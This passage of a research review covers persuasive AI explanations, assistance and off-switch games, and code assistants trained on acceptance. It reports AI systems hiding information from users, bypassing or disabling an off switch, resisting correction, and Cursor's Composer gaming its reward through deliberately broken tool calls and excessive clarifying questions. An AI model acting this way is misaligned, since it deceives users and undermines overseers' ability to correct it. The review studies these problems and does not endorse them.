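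Trust also depended on how easily people could check an answer. On easy questions, trust scores were 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, while on hard questions wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones. Explanations with citations and statistics earned more trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. But nobody rated answers that came without an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much of the trust the explanations created.

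An honest adviser can also write persuasively. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations make people follow an AI more often. In the study, 320 people predicted incomes or whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o made a prediction and, for three-quarters of the participants, defended it in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Reliance rose significantly only with neutral explanations and marginally with somewhat persuasive ones, although the researchers had expected it to increase with persuasiveness. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because people with explanations also followed wrong predictions more often, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for right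 ones.

This result differs from the accuracy gains Li and Yin reported on a similar income task. GPT-4o defended every prediction in the same style, so readers could not use the style to tell good predictions from bad. Li and Yin's search could produce a convincing explanation in one case and an unconvincing one in the next, depending on the target.

Readers may also look for the wrong signs of quality. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,440 decisions by 23 experienced trivia players on whether to adopt an AI teammate's answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. An adviser rewarded when people accept its answers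 would therefore gain by adding quotations even when its reasoning was poor.

### Explanations that changed little

In some studies, explanations did not measurably affect acceptance or confidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, to accept or decline six suggested changes to a shift plan. The staff accepted 4.50 suggestions on average with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without. Neither difference was significant.

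The explanations were short, rule-generated texts such as "reduction of overstaffing", and nobody had designed them to persuade. Staff accepted about as much advice with explanations as without, though with 16 people the study could easily have missed a change of half a suggestion. Eye tracking showed that with explanations, staff spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice instead of 19%, and 65% instead of 73% on the shift plan, which they could have used to check the advice.

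*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar null result from a larger experiment with about 200 people. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or none. How much they said they relied on the AI did not differ significantly either.

### How far the effect extends

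The studies differ in who took part and what the researchers measured, as well as in the explanations.

| Study | Participants | Explanations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | 1,189 online participants across all test groups | Numbers fitted to a target decision | Less fair or more accurate decisions, each on three of four tasks |
| *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* | 1,192 | Deceptive or honest text about headlines | Deceptive text changed beliefs more |
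| Fan and colleagues | 205 from a university and an online marketplace | Text defending right or wrong answers | Similar trust in both when people judged by the explanation |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 online participants | Text defending the AI's actual prediction | Some increase in reliance, none in accuracy |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | 16 hospital staff | Short rule-based reasons | No significant change in acceptance or confidence |

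The large effects come from explanations that someone computed or wrote to support a chosen conclusion, true or not. The null results don't show that people can resist steering, because the explanations in those studies weren't designed to steer them. But the evidence that steering changes decisions, and not only beliefs or trust, comes mainly from Li and Yin's online participants, who had little at stake and no professional knowledge of the cases. Ward managers may be harder to steer because they know their own staff, and in the trust ratings people with relevant knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These experiments also gave people one fixed explanation per case, whereas an adviser in conversation can respond to objections.

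Professionals would still have trouble checking an explanation by themselves. An auditor with access to the AI model could expose Li and Yin's manipulation by recomputing the LIME or SHAP contributions and comparing them with those on the screen. But the bail rules would have passed a test of whether an explanation reproduces the model's predictions, because they agreed with the classifier about 98% of the time. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students query the classifier in different ways, such as checking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. For written explanations, Fan and colleagues propose software that checks every citation and number and marks those it cannot verify, but they have not tested whether this helps.

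## Assistants that share the person's goal and still withhold information

Li and Yin's explanations made people more accurate or more biased, depending on the target the designers chose. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant whose target is whatever the person herself wants sometimes does best by showing her less than it could.

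### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to infer her preferences from her actions. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know how likely each possible goal was at the start, so the person can work out what the assistant will conclude from what she does. She may then choose an action partly to teach the assistant about her preferences. Unlike the advisers described so far, the assistant can often act by itself as well as advise.

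Most research on these games uses only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is an exception. It describes an assistant that learned to help construct buildings in the video game Minecraft. There were about 10^400 possible designs, and only a simulated person could see the right one. The assistant built about 27% of the target building.

Earlier analyses also assumed that both players see everything relevant about the world. Emmons and colleagues let each see only a part, which can lead the assistant to conceal information but doesn't always. In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If she can't tell whether the installation worked, the experiment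 is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant first switches on the error log, she runs the experiment only when CUDA is installed and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant gets the same payoff, so it reveals its own failures. Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an assistant trained for people's approval can instead gain by hiding error messages.

### What counts as interference

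To compare what a person learns from two signals, Emmons and colleagues use a definition that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s. Signal *X* is at least as informative as signal *Y* if some procedure *F*, possibly a random one, turns *X* into *Y*:

*F*(*X*) has the same distribution as *Y*, in every state of the world.

*X* is more informative than *Y* if a procedure can turn *X* into *Y* using only *X*, not the state of the world itself, and no procedure can turn *Y* back into *X*. For example, a thermometer reading of 12°C is more informative than the message "above freezing", because anyone can derive the message from the reading but not the reading from the message.

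*Observation interference* is an action by the assistant that gives the person a less informative signal than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff. Requiring the same effect and payoff excludes cases where the assistant leaves her less informed because the more informative action would be worse in other ways.

Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference from deception. They prove that a person can still form calibrated beliefs if she knows the assistant's policy, because she can take into account what the assistant hides. Interference then makes her less certain but doesn't mislead her on average. The result for the persuasion game relies on the same assumption.

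### Passing on what only the assistant knows

Suppose a person asks an assistant which of ten CUDA versions she can install. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Installing one that works is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The assistant knows which versions work, but it can only remove entries from the list of available versions. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If three versions are available and one works, removing the other two raises her chance of picking the right one from 1/3 to 1.

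Each removal is interference, because anyone with the full list could produce the shorter one by deleting the same entries. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal solution of this game involves interference. The person can take the list at face value and still choose correctly, without knowing what the assistant is doing.

This incentive disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't. It also disappears if the assistant can send her any message without effort for either of them, because it could then show her the full list and tell her which version works. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

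The definition also treats each removal separately. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. She couldn't have made the short list herself because she wouldn't have known which entries to delete. The policy as a whole therefore doesn't interfere, even though the individual removals do.

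Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has at least one optimal pair of policies, one for each player, in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. In simplified form, their proof picks the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the world. Suppose another policy had the same effects on the world but gave her a more informative signal, leaving her less uncertain. She could convert that signal into the old one and choose as before, so the payoff would not change and the other policy would also be optimal. But no optimal policy leaves her less uncertain than the one they picked, so no such policy exists. The result extends a classic theorem that a single rational decision-maker can never expect to do worse with free information.

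The theorem guarantees only that one such solution exists. That solution depends on the person's behaviour too, and can require her to follow a convention that would not occur to anyone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how the person and the assistant could learn good conventions by playing repeatedly, but its algorithms prescribe the behaviour of both.

### Finding out what the person prefers

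An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person prefers. In the paper's example, a person chooses one of two computers in a shared cluster to run a job. Some computers specialize in graphics chips and others in ordinary processors, which come from either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about the type of computer and only a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference and must later choose a type for her.

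If both computers have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. But the assistant can make one of them look like a graphics computer, so that her choice reveals which type she prefers. In the paper's example, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type is worth 10 later. If each preference is equally likely, an honest display gives her an average of 1 now and 5 later, for a total of 6. The false display gives her an average of 0.5 now and 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

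Here the assistant shows her a computer that doesn't exist. Emmons and colleagues still call this interference because she would allow for that possibility if she knew the assistant's policy. A user who didn't know the policy would falsely believe that the computer exists.

The two could avoid the false display by agreeing on a code, for instance that she picks the left-hand computer whenever she prefers graphics chips. Such a code is the non-interfering solution the theorem guarantees, but to follow it she must ignore which computer she would rather use. If both can send messages freely, the assistant can ask her what she prefers, and Emmons and colleagues prove that it then has no need to interfere. They point out that asking becomes cumbersome if the assistant has many decisions to make.

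### Sparing an error-prone person a harder choice

The remaining incentive arises when people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value.

In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. She averages 3.862 with the manual and 3.928 with the summary. A person who never made mistakes would average 4 with either.

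The researchers say that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. The summary helps because it hides the cases where little is at stake. A simpler example, which is not from the paper, shows how this works. Option A beats option B by 2 in one state and by 6 in another, and the two states are equally likely. The person picks B with probability

1/(1 + exp(*d*)),

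where *d* is the gap she perceives. If the assistant tells her nothing about the state, she perceives the average gap of 4.

| What the assistant shows | Chance of picking B when the gap is 2 | Chance of picking B when the gap is 6 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 11.9% | 0.2% | 0.127 |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.072 |

When she knows the state, she loses less in the case with a gap of 6 but much more in the case with a gap of 2. Her average loss is therefore larger, even though the information is true and free. The assistant shares that loss, so its best choice is not to tell her the state.

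Messages don't remove this incentive, because neither side knows anything the other needs to hear. The incentive would disappear if she chose without errors, since she would pick A in both states. It can also disappear if she makes more errors. Suppose she responds only a quarter as strongly to the gap, so that *d*/4 replaces *d* in the formula. She then loses 0.925 on average if she knows the state and 1.076 if she doesn't, so the assistant should tell her. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information never reduces the average payoff for people who choose almost at random. They also prove that hiding the size of the gap is better for people who rarely make mistakes, if the same option is best in every state.

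In the original example, an assistant that could make her believe the gap was always 6 would reduce her average loss further, to 0.010. The exaggerated confidence scores that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested work in a similar way.

### Hiding products from a shopper

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which interference has a drawback. A shopper chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide any product so that she cannot choose it. The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest expected second quality, but this may remove one with a high first quality.

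The researchers ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. When the assistant knew the second quality of two products and the shopper chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products, which made the choice for her. When she paid more attention to what she saw, hiding too many products did more harm than good. If the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the payoff. It benefited from hiding more products as its private information increased.

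The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. The next table gives the average value of the chosen product for a careful shopper, who always picks the visible product with the highest first quality, and for a shopper who picks at random.

| Products hidden | Careful shopper, assistant knows nothing | Careful shopper, assistant knows all five | Random shopper, assistant knows all five |
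|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

In the middle column, the average payoff is the same whether the assistant hides nothing and leaves the whole decision to the shopper, or hides four products and makes the decision itself.

The study used only simulated shoppers, which infer nothing when a product is missing. Finding optimal policies is also computationally very hard in general, so real assistants may not find the ones the theorems describe.

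### When the assistant lets the person switch it off

An assistant that can act on its own can also take a decision away from someone by not asking her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. The assistant has one possible action, and only the person knows what it is worth to her. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to permit it or switch the assistant off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch.

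Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. If the assistant waits, a rational person permits the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which is worth 6 on average, so the assistant waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. The assistant has no reason to resist being switched off, because the person switches it off only when that is better for both of them.

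If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant has to compare her judgment with its own. In the example, if she makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. The assistant should therefore wait if she is wrong less than 40% of the time, which is how often it would be wrong if it acted at once. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. An ideal rejector in learning to defer makes the same comparison.

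Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. But an assistant that is certain of its goal withholds the off switch from anyone who might make a mistake.

For a belief about the action's value that follows a normal distribution, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

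Δ = *σ*² × (average slope of her response) − |*μ*| × (chance that she overrules the assistant).

The slope measures how much more likely she is to permit the action as its value rises. The second term is the expected loss if she overruled the assistant at random. The assistant defers when the first term is larger than the second, which happens when the assistant is uncertain enough and she responds strongly enough to the action's real value.

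Designers can make the assistant defer more by making it more uncertain, but an assistant that is too uncertain is ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the assistant creates the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence, since an overconfident assistant is hard to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

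The result also holds only if the assistant loses little by asking and the person is the only source of information about her goal. In the example with a rational person, waiting gains 4, so an assistant that lost more than 4 by asking would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the assistant could learn the goal from another source, it might disable its off switch, learn the goal, and then decide.

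### When each of them knows something different

The person in that game knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an assistant may then bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal.

In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is an old or a new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

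| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she permits the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. Running old code gains 3 on one system and loses 1 on the other, and she can infer from the waiting that the code is new. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2.

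Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the person knows. It never needs to defer if she knows nothing relevant beyond what it knows. Informing her better does not always make the assistant defer more, as a second version of the example shows. This version has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

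| Her system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first, the person sees only the first digit of her version number. She can't distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, so she refuses the code on both and permits it on 2.0. The assistant does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1.

If she can see the full number, she can permit type B on version 1.1, where it works, and still refuse it on 1.0, where it does serious damage. But the same rule gives the wrong answer for type A, which helps on version 1.0 and does harm on 1.1. The assistant therefore does best to run type A without asking and wait for her decision only with type B. The average payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant waited every time.

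Giving the assistant less information or more ways to communicate can also make it defer less. In one set of examples, an assistant that can't send messages always waits. With two possible messages, it waits only in rare cases, because it uses the messages to help the person decide those cases and handles the common case itself. With a third message, it can tell her everything it knows, and it can again always wait without loss.

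Some of this behaviour depends on the person drawing conclusions from the assistant's decision to wait, which many people would not do. But Garber and colleagues show that even if she draws none, giving her better information can make the assistant defer to her less. In that case, it can also lower their shared payoff, so an assistant that controlled what she saw could have a reason to keep her less informed.

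### How much rests on the shared goal

In all these games, the assistant withholds information or acts alone only because this raises the person's payoff. Newer models in which both sides have private information, such as the one in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), also give the assistant and the person the same payoff. In practice, designers have to train an assistant on something they can measure, such as how often people accept its recommendations.

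In the example with options A and B, suppose the assistant recommends A and its designers score it on acceptance. The person picks A 94% of the time if she knows the state and 98% if she doesn't, so the assistant hides the state, as one that shared her goal would. If she responds only a quarter as strongly to the gap, she picks A 72% of the time with the information and 73% without it, so the assistant still hides the state. But she now loses more without the information, so an assistant that shared her goal would tell her the state. With this pattern of errors, hiding the gap always raises acceptance, whether or not it helps her.

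Even an assistant that shares the person's goal can do harm if it is wrong about her. If it thinks she responds fully to the gap but she responds only a quarter as strongly, it will hide the state and raise her average loss from 0.925 to 1.076. In the off-switch example, if the assistant is 95% sure that the action is good when the real chance is 60%, and she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, it will act without waiting for her decision. Its average payoff will be 2, when waiting would have given 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a more general finding by Carey that an assistant with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction within an assistance game.

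The payoff in the model may also leave out things the person cares about, so maximizing it may not serve all of her preferences. Garber and colleagues make this point about shutdown. A shopper, for example, might want to choose for herself even if the assistant would choose equally well. If the payoff included that preference, the assistant would have a reason to hide fewer products.

Some researchers therefore don't rely on the shared payoff alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game, adding separate terms to the assistant's objective to keep it correctable, including one for whether its off switch still works. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when a person should oversee an AI agent and does not require the agent to be uncertain about the person's preferences.

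A user can't tell from a shortened list why the assistant shortened it. If the assistant's maker earned a fee for one CUDA version, the assistant could hide the others, and the user would see only that they were missing. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. An assistant that shared the user's goal would lose nothing by showing the hidden versions marked "incompatible", provided she understood the label, while the maker of the other assistant could lose its fee. Disclosure is more likely to work against the user's interests when the assistant hides information to prevent mistakes. If it told her that the gap between A and B was only 2, she would again pick the wrong option 12% of the time.

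## Code assistants trained on whether programmers accept their suggestions

Makers of code assistants can score their products on whether programmers accept their suggestions, because the software records each decision automatically. GitHub Copilot, for example, shows a suggestion in grey text at the cursor, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. Programmers produce this record just by working, whereas chatbot users have to stop to rate an answer. Companies first used such records to choose when to show a suggestion, and later to train the models that write them.

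### Copilot's filter

In 2022, Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot software that runs on a programmer's computer and described it in *copilot internals*. Before requesting a suggestion from the language model, the software calculated a score, and it didn't send the request if the score was below 15%. The score came from a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The 11 inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion.

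An opening parenthesis before the cursor added 0.932 to the sum, and a closing one subtracted 0.999. If the other facts alone would give a score of 25%, an opening parenthesis raises it to 46%, so Copilot requests a suggestion. A closing one lowers it to 11%, so the programmer sees no suggestion.

GitHub had not published what the score was meant to predict. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, guesses that it was the chance that a programmer would accept the suggestion. GitHub (2023) confirmed that Copilot used a small model of this kind, and reported that the model raised acceptance rates and reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

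This filter can hide a suggestion but cannot rewrite it, so it has little scope to influence the programmer. It raises the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that she would probably reject.

### What 535 programmers accepted

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a filter should hide a suggestion. They assume that the aim is to save the programmer time. Showing a suggestion then helps only if

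chance of acceptance > (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit the code after accepting it).

Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes 4 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand takes 30 seconds and editing the suggestion takes 10, so accepting it saves 20. The suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 4/20, or 20%. For a longer suggestion that takes 12 seconds to check and saves 120, the threshold is only 10%. A filter that applies the same threshold to every suggestion will therefore hide some long ones that are worth showing. The researchers built their filter on the chance of acceptance alone because they could not predict checking times much better than by always guessing the median.

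The researchers had two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft programmers who used Copilot to write Python. The programmers saw about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth of them. The researchers trained a model on part of these records to predict acceptance, then used the rest to calculate what would have happened if the filter had hidden the suggestions least likely to be accepted. The last two columns of the next table are derived from their figures.

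| Suggestions hidden | Share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | Accepted suggestions left, per 100 originally shown | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.5 | 22.5% |
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 21.2 | 28% |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | 17.9 | 38% |

The paper itself gives an acceptance rate of 45.6% for the last row, which Mozannar and colleagues expect to be an overestimate. Their formula removes only 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, but the filter would have hidden about a fifth of them. The acceptance rate can therefore rise steeply while the programmer gets less of the code she wants.

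The researchers did not use the filter to hide suggestions from working programmers, although GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot. They say that only a user study could show whether the filter makes people more productive, and warn that acceptance may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In earlier work by the same group, 21 programmers labelled recordings of their own sessions with states such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels to a model that predicted acceptance raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that a disproportionate share of accepted suggestions went to developers and projects that had accepted many before. An assistant's acceptance rate can therefore rise because its users change,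 with no change in its code.

### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues also considered using predicted acceptance to choose between several suggestions, but expected this to select fragments. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has an 80% chance of being right if the lines before it are right, and the programmer accepts only code that is entirely right. She would accept the first line alone 80% of the time and the whole suggestion 33% of the time. A model scored on acceptance would therefore score higher by offering only the first line, even though the full suggestion would give her an average of 1.6 correct lines instead of 0.8.

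To test this, the researchers took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and split off the first token (a word, symbol or part of a word) of each, then the first two tokens, and so on up to the complete solution. They then used a model trained on the Copilot records to predict which of these pieces a programmer would be most likely to accept. The complete solution was the most useful, since the shorter pieces were correct but unfinished.

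When the model received only the description of the problem, the lengths of the highest-scoring pieces were evenly spread. When it also received the first one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems, and was a single token in at least 40. Part of this bias toward short pieces may come from the training records, since Copilot may have shown programmers mostly short suggestions.

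GitHub's *The road to better completions* later described the same problem in Copilot. The company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other targets, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then wrote overly long completions full of unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those. The company says its newer model produces 20% more accepted and retained characters and has a 12% higher acceptance rate.

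Measuring acceptance can also undervalue a suggestion that helps a programmer who doesn't use it. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) point out in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a suggestion with the wrong arguments may remind a programmer of a function's name before she rejects it. When they trained their filter, they counted every suggestion that a programmer had requested by keystroke as worth showing, even if she rejected it.

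### Acceptance as a reward in Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses acceptance to train the model that writes the suggestions. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

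0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

If the model receives a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing, it should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. Developers can set any other threshold *t* by using a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection.

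Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning. Each training step needs data from the current version, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Because the average reward rises with *p*, it also favors whichever suggestion programmers are more likely to accept. Suppose the model could offer a complete function with a 40% chance of acceptance or only the function's first line with an 80% chance. The function would earn 0.15 on average and the line 0.55. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of the suggestion into account, which may prevent this preference for short suggestions. But if programmers accept incorrect code that looks right as often as correct code, both still earn the same reward.

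Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers accepted 20 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79 and still accept about 20, so the number they reject would fall from 80 to 59. Programmers benefit from having fewer interruptions, but neither the number of suggestions nor the acceptance rate measures the quality of the code they accepted.

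### Training Composer on its users

Cursor's Composer is an *agent* that reads files, runs commands and edits a whole codebase at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company trains it on live users. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they used real users instead of simulated ones. Cursor can find out which behaviour earns a good response by trying it on customers, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues needed a behaviour model to find out which confidence scores would change people's answers.

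Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its model. It converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it for serious regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time:

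| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Cursor did not publish the number of users, the margin of error, or how long an edit had to stay in the code. Dissatisfied messages could have fallen because the code was better or because Composer described the same code more reassuringly. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that Composer learned to reassure people, but a reward based on users' replies would not distinguish that from writing better code.

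Composer did learn two other ways to earn reward without doing better work. The first involved *tool calls*, the instructions by which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken tool call. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, an agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task earns −0.6 on average by trying, while a broken call leaves its reward unaffected. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues say it did so "deliberately", but training could produce this pattern without any plan in the model. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

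In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A programmer would probably have taken such a question as a sign of care. Cursor wants the agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but under this reward, asking too much was never worse than editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

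### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain an error. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving." In their view, each attempt at reward hacking alerts developers to a flaw in the training process.

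Their own examples support this only in part. They say they caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls. Users' responses to the broken calls could not have corrected the model, because Cursor was discarding those training examples. Users' annoyance improves a model only if the company records it and converts it into the right reward.

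The argument is stronger for faults that users notice quickly. If an edit stops a program from running, the programmer will probably undo it or complain, and that response usually reaches Composer within an hour. A security hole or a function that fails only on rare inputs may go unnoticed for months, by which time the model has already received its reward. The next table gives a made-up example of two ways an agent could write code.

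| Way of writing | Edits users keep after an hour | Kept edits with a fault that appears later | Kept edits without such a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 76% |
| Hasty | 85% | 15% | 72% |

The hasty code might do better in the first hour because leaving out the checks for unusual inputs makes it shorter and easier to read. A reward based on that hour would favour it, although the careful code leaves users with more edits that are sound. This can happen even when no user tolerates faults, because users cannot react to a fault they haven't seen.

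Programmers may be checking suggestions less closely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports, from Cursor's data, that the share of developers using Cursor who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month of 2026. If a programmer doesn't read an edit, her acceptance is weak evidence of its quality.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It may also be harder to learn from. Cursor says in its discussion of the later Composer 2.5 that assigning credit is becoming harder as a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A fault that appears months later would raise the same problem, because someone would have to trace it to the edit that caused it.

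### What persistence adds

A company can wait to see whether an edit lasts before counting it as a success. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals, to see when users have to correct the agent's work. Thakkar found that Copilot was already doing something similar in 2022. It checked accepted suggestions at five points between 15 seconds and 10 minutes later, and counted one as still present if less than about half of its wording had changed.

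Programmers often accept a suggestion in order to edit it, or accept it and then delete it once they have read it properly. For that reason, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the initial acceptance rate misleading and proposes a stricter measure, by which users accepted 49.1% of Lightspeed's suggestions.

Measuring whether accepted code persists still reveals a fault only if someone finds it before the interval ends. A speaker presenting Cursor's data uses a 60-minute interval and acknowledges that the right length is debatable, according to an unofficial transcript on FindTube. In the made-up example, if half of the later faults appear within a month and users remove the code containing them, 78% of the careful edits and 78.6% of the hasty ones remain, so even a month is too short for the measure to favour the careful code.

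A longer interval also conflicts with how Cursor trains its model. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the current version, because older data is harder to learn from and makes the model more likely to over-optimize the reward. With a new version every five hours, a month-old edit could come from a model 144 versions out of date. It is therefore more practical to use long-term persistence to check the training than to reward the model.

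Programmers may also keep code for reasons other than its quality, such as when nobody understands it or other code depends on it. They may also replace good code when requirements change. If a model were rewarded for how long its code stays in use, it could gain by writing code that is difficult to remove.

### Independent evidence on acceptance and quality

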